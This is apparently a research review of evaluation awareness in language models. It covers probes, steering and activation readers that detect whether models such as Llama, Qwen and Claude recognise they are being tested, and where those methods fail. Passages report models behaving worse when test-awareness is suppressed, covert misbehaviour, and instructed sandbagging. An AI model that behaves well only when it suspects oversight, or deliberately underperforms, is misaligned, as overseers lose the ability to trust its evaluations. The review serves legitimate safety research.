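In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In one training pair, they asked the model whether it knew it was being evaluated and supplied the answer themselves, "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at these paired answers. The probe they preferred separated descriptions of testing from descriptions of deployment with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only text length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The 0.816 is somewhat too high because they picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset. A classifier that counted words would have been a stricter baseline.

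In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared a probe for test awareness with the models' own mentions of being tested, using the same prompts for both. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model reads that it is talking to a real user, and in the other, that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the probe distinguished real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, though at several other layers it did worse than chance. The models rarely mentioned being tested, and a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies.

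The prompts the probe scored as most test-like weren't the ones on which the models mentioned testing. The correlation between probe scores and mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction correlated more strongly with mentions. Mentions may have been too rare to correlate strongly with anything. The probe and the mentions may also reflect different things, with the probe detecting how tests are written.

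### Recognising a test or its format

Many benchmark questions have lettered options, a fixed layout and one right answer, while real users write more loosely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from source by having a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions. She trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, labelling benchmark questions as tests and chat messages of similar length as real use. She trained another on all four kinds of text in the table. The table shows how often each probe classified a text as a test.

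| Text | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe responded to the format of the requests more than to formal language, since rewriting them in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it.

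Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real distinction, but this doesn't follow, because all the real requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection. The probe may have learned what that collection's users tend to ask about. The last row makes this more likely. A dialogue's opening line seldom reveals that it belongs to a benchmark, so a probe that flags every such line has probably learned to recognise their source, as Fomin's probes for harmful requests may have done. Neither probe flagged the requests in AdvBench or HarmBench, which are also tests.

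Format can be evidence of a test, however. People who need help rarely write out four lettered options, so a model can reasonably infer a test from them. But a probe can detect the options whether or not the model has made that inference. A researcher can better distinguish these cases by keeping the question the same and changing what the model is told about it.

### A model trained to leave a mark

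Donnelly and colleagues did this with a model that marks its replies when it suspects a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their replies whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol gives each prompt a label that depends on how the model took it, which the source of a transcript can't provide.

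The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the instructions said only that the model belonged to this family, when they also said whether this was an evaluation, and when the researchers steered the activations instead. The steering direction came from prompts like those used for Heidari's probe.

| Messages | No further information | Told it is a test | Told it isn't | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "real use" |
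|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

With one sentence in the instructions, the model left the symbol off nearly all the exam questions, so it wasn't just adding it to anything with lettered options. It might still be following a rule such as "mark exam questions unless the instructions say there is no test", which doesn't require a belief about the user. It also hardly ever marked the harmful requests without being told, although the original Qwen had sometimes remarked on the intent behind them.

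The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later on. They built them all on the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Across four datasets, the median AUC was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.632 for the best oracle reading and 0.717 for the best lens reading. The best probe reached 0.794 on the real conversations but was no better than guessing on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness.

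The high score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, also had a trivial explanation. Every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

The direction used for steering predicted the symbol no better than chance on the real conversations (0.477), yet steering along it raised the symbol's rate in those conversations from 14.8% to 37.5%. Adding a direction can evidently change a model's behavior even if differences along it don't explain the model's normal behavior. The training may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would put methods built on the original Qwen at a disadvantage.

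### When the model mentions nothing

Developers have looked for signs that their own models recognize tests without saying so, and have described the results in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic examined features, or components, of the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for ideas like "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger over training. They were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

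Anthropic didn't publish full results for the smaller Haiku 4.5 from its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets. The model had often mentioned being tested. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic says it expects that the model remained aware of the testing even when it didn't mention it, but Anthropic didn't measure this.

In a later card, according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, activations suggested that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Of the conversation turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were unclear. The model therefore mentioned testing in at least 1.1% of turns, and the activations clearly agreed in only about a quarter of these, so reading activations missed most of what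 the model said outright, although it also found much that the text didn't contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary words. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. The model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test. In one transcript, the model voiced no suspicion when it declined to blackmail an engineer, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

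Flagging a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions refers to a test makes false alarms more likely. If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly referring to a test, and these errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999^50). It flagged 2 of 50 real programming conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. The method also missed cases on the blackmail test, where it found awareness less often than the model mentioned it, partly because the mentions took up only a few tokens of a long reply.

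The researchers had no direct record of what the model believed, so they also checked the measure by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were small enough to be chance. In their example, a multiple-choice chemistry question becomes a message from someone who has just made the compound in the lab. This changes the format as well as the apparent purpose, so a method that detected only exam formats would show the same fall. Some of the descriptions they counted as signs of awareness do little more than name a format, such as that of the programming benchmark SWE-bench.

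They also steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. But they had added that direction to the same activations the method then described, so the result is little evidence that the model's belief changed. The same problem arises when a probe reads its own steering vector.

### Does the behaviour change?

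If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, steering it away from that suspicion should make it behave worse. Transformer reports that suppressing the features linked to this suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 greatly reduced mentions of testing and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI saw the same pattern when they edited a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. According to Hobbhahn, covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about testing and less common when they inserted them.

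Other results are weaker or less consistent. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentions of testing had only a limited effect on behaviour. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) report that one model carried out a harmful task only after they steered it away from thinking about tests, but that steering towards awareness turned other refusals into compliance. The prediction is partly wrong, because a model that believes a scenario is hypothetical may comply because it assumes that doing so is harmless.

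Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering could undo deliberate underperformance. They instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of that loss, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Steering with features related to deception and testing recovered up to 25%. However, a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, so the 25% is weak evidence that the model was using a representation of the test.

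Failing to steer a model's behaviour doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, though. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports strong probe results in 35 open models. The researchers tried steering a single layer in three of them, which barely changed behaviour, and then switched to steering several layers at once. Donnelly's group, whose steering worked, steered six layers.

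Successful steering can be just as hard to interpret. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "AI evaluator", the models' scores for mentioning tests rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. As with Kwon's direction for recognition, the steering may have changed how the models represented the user or just made certain words more likely.

Anthropic raises a different problem in the system card for Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the model's representations of testing modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and otherwise had limited effects. This may mean the model is less careful with people it believes are real users. But the model may also spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would consider this with real users too and be just as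 careful.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by using harmful requests that the model takes to be real. If the model refuses only to please testers, it should already cooperate with many of these requests, and steering should change little. If steering removes a general wariness, cooperation should rise here too. Researchers would need to confirm that the model took the requests to be real, but asking it could make it suspect a test.
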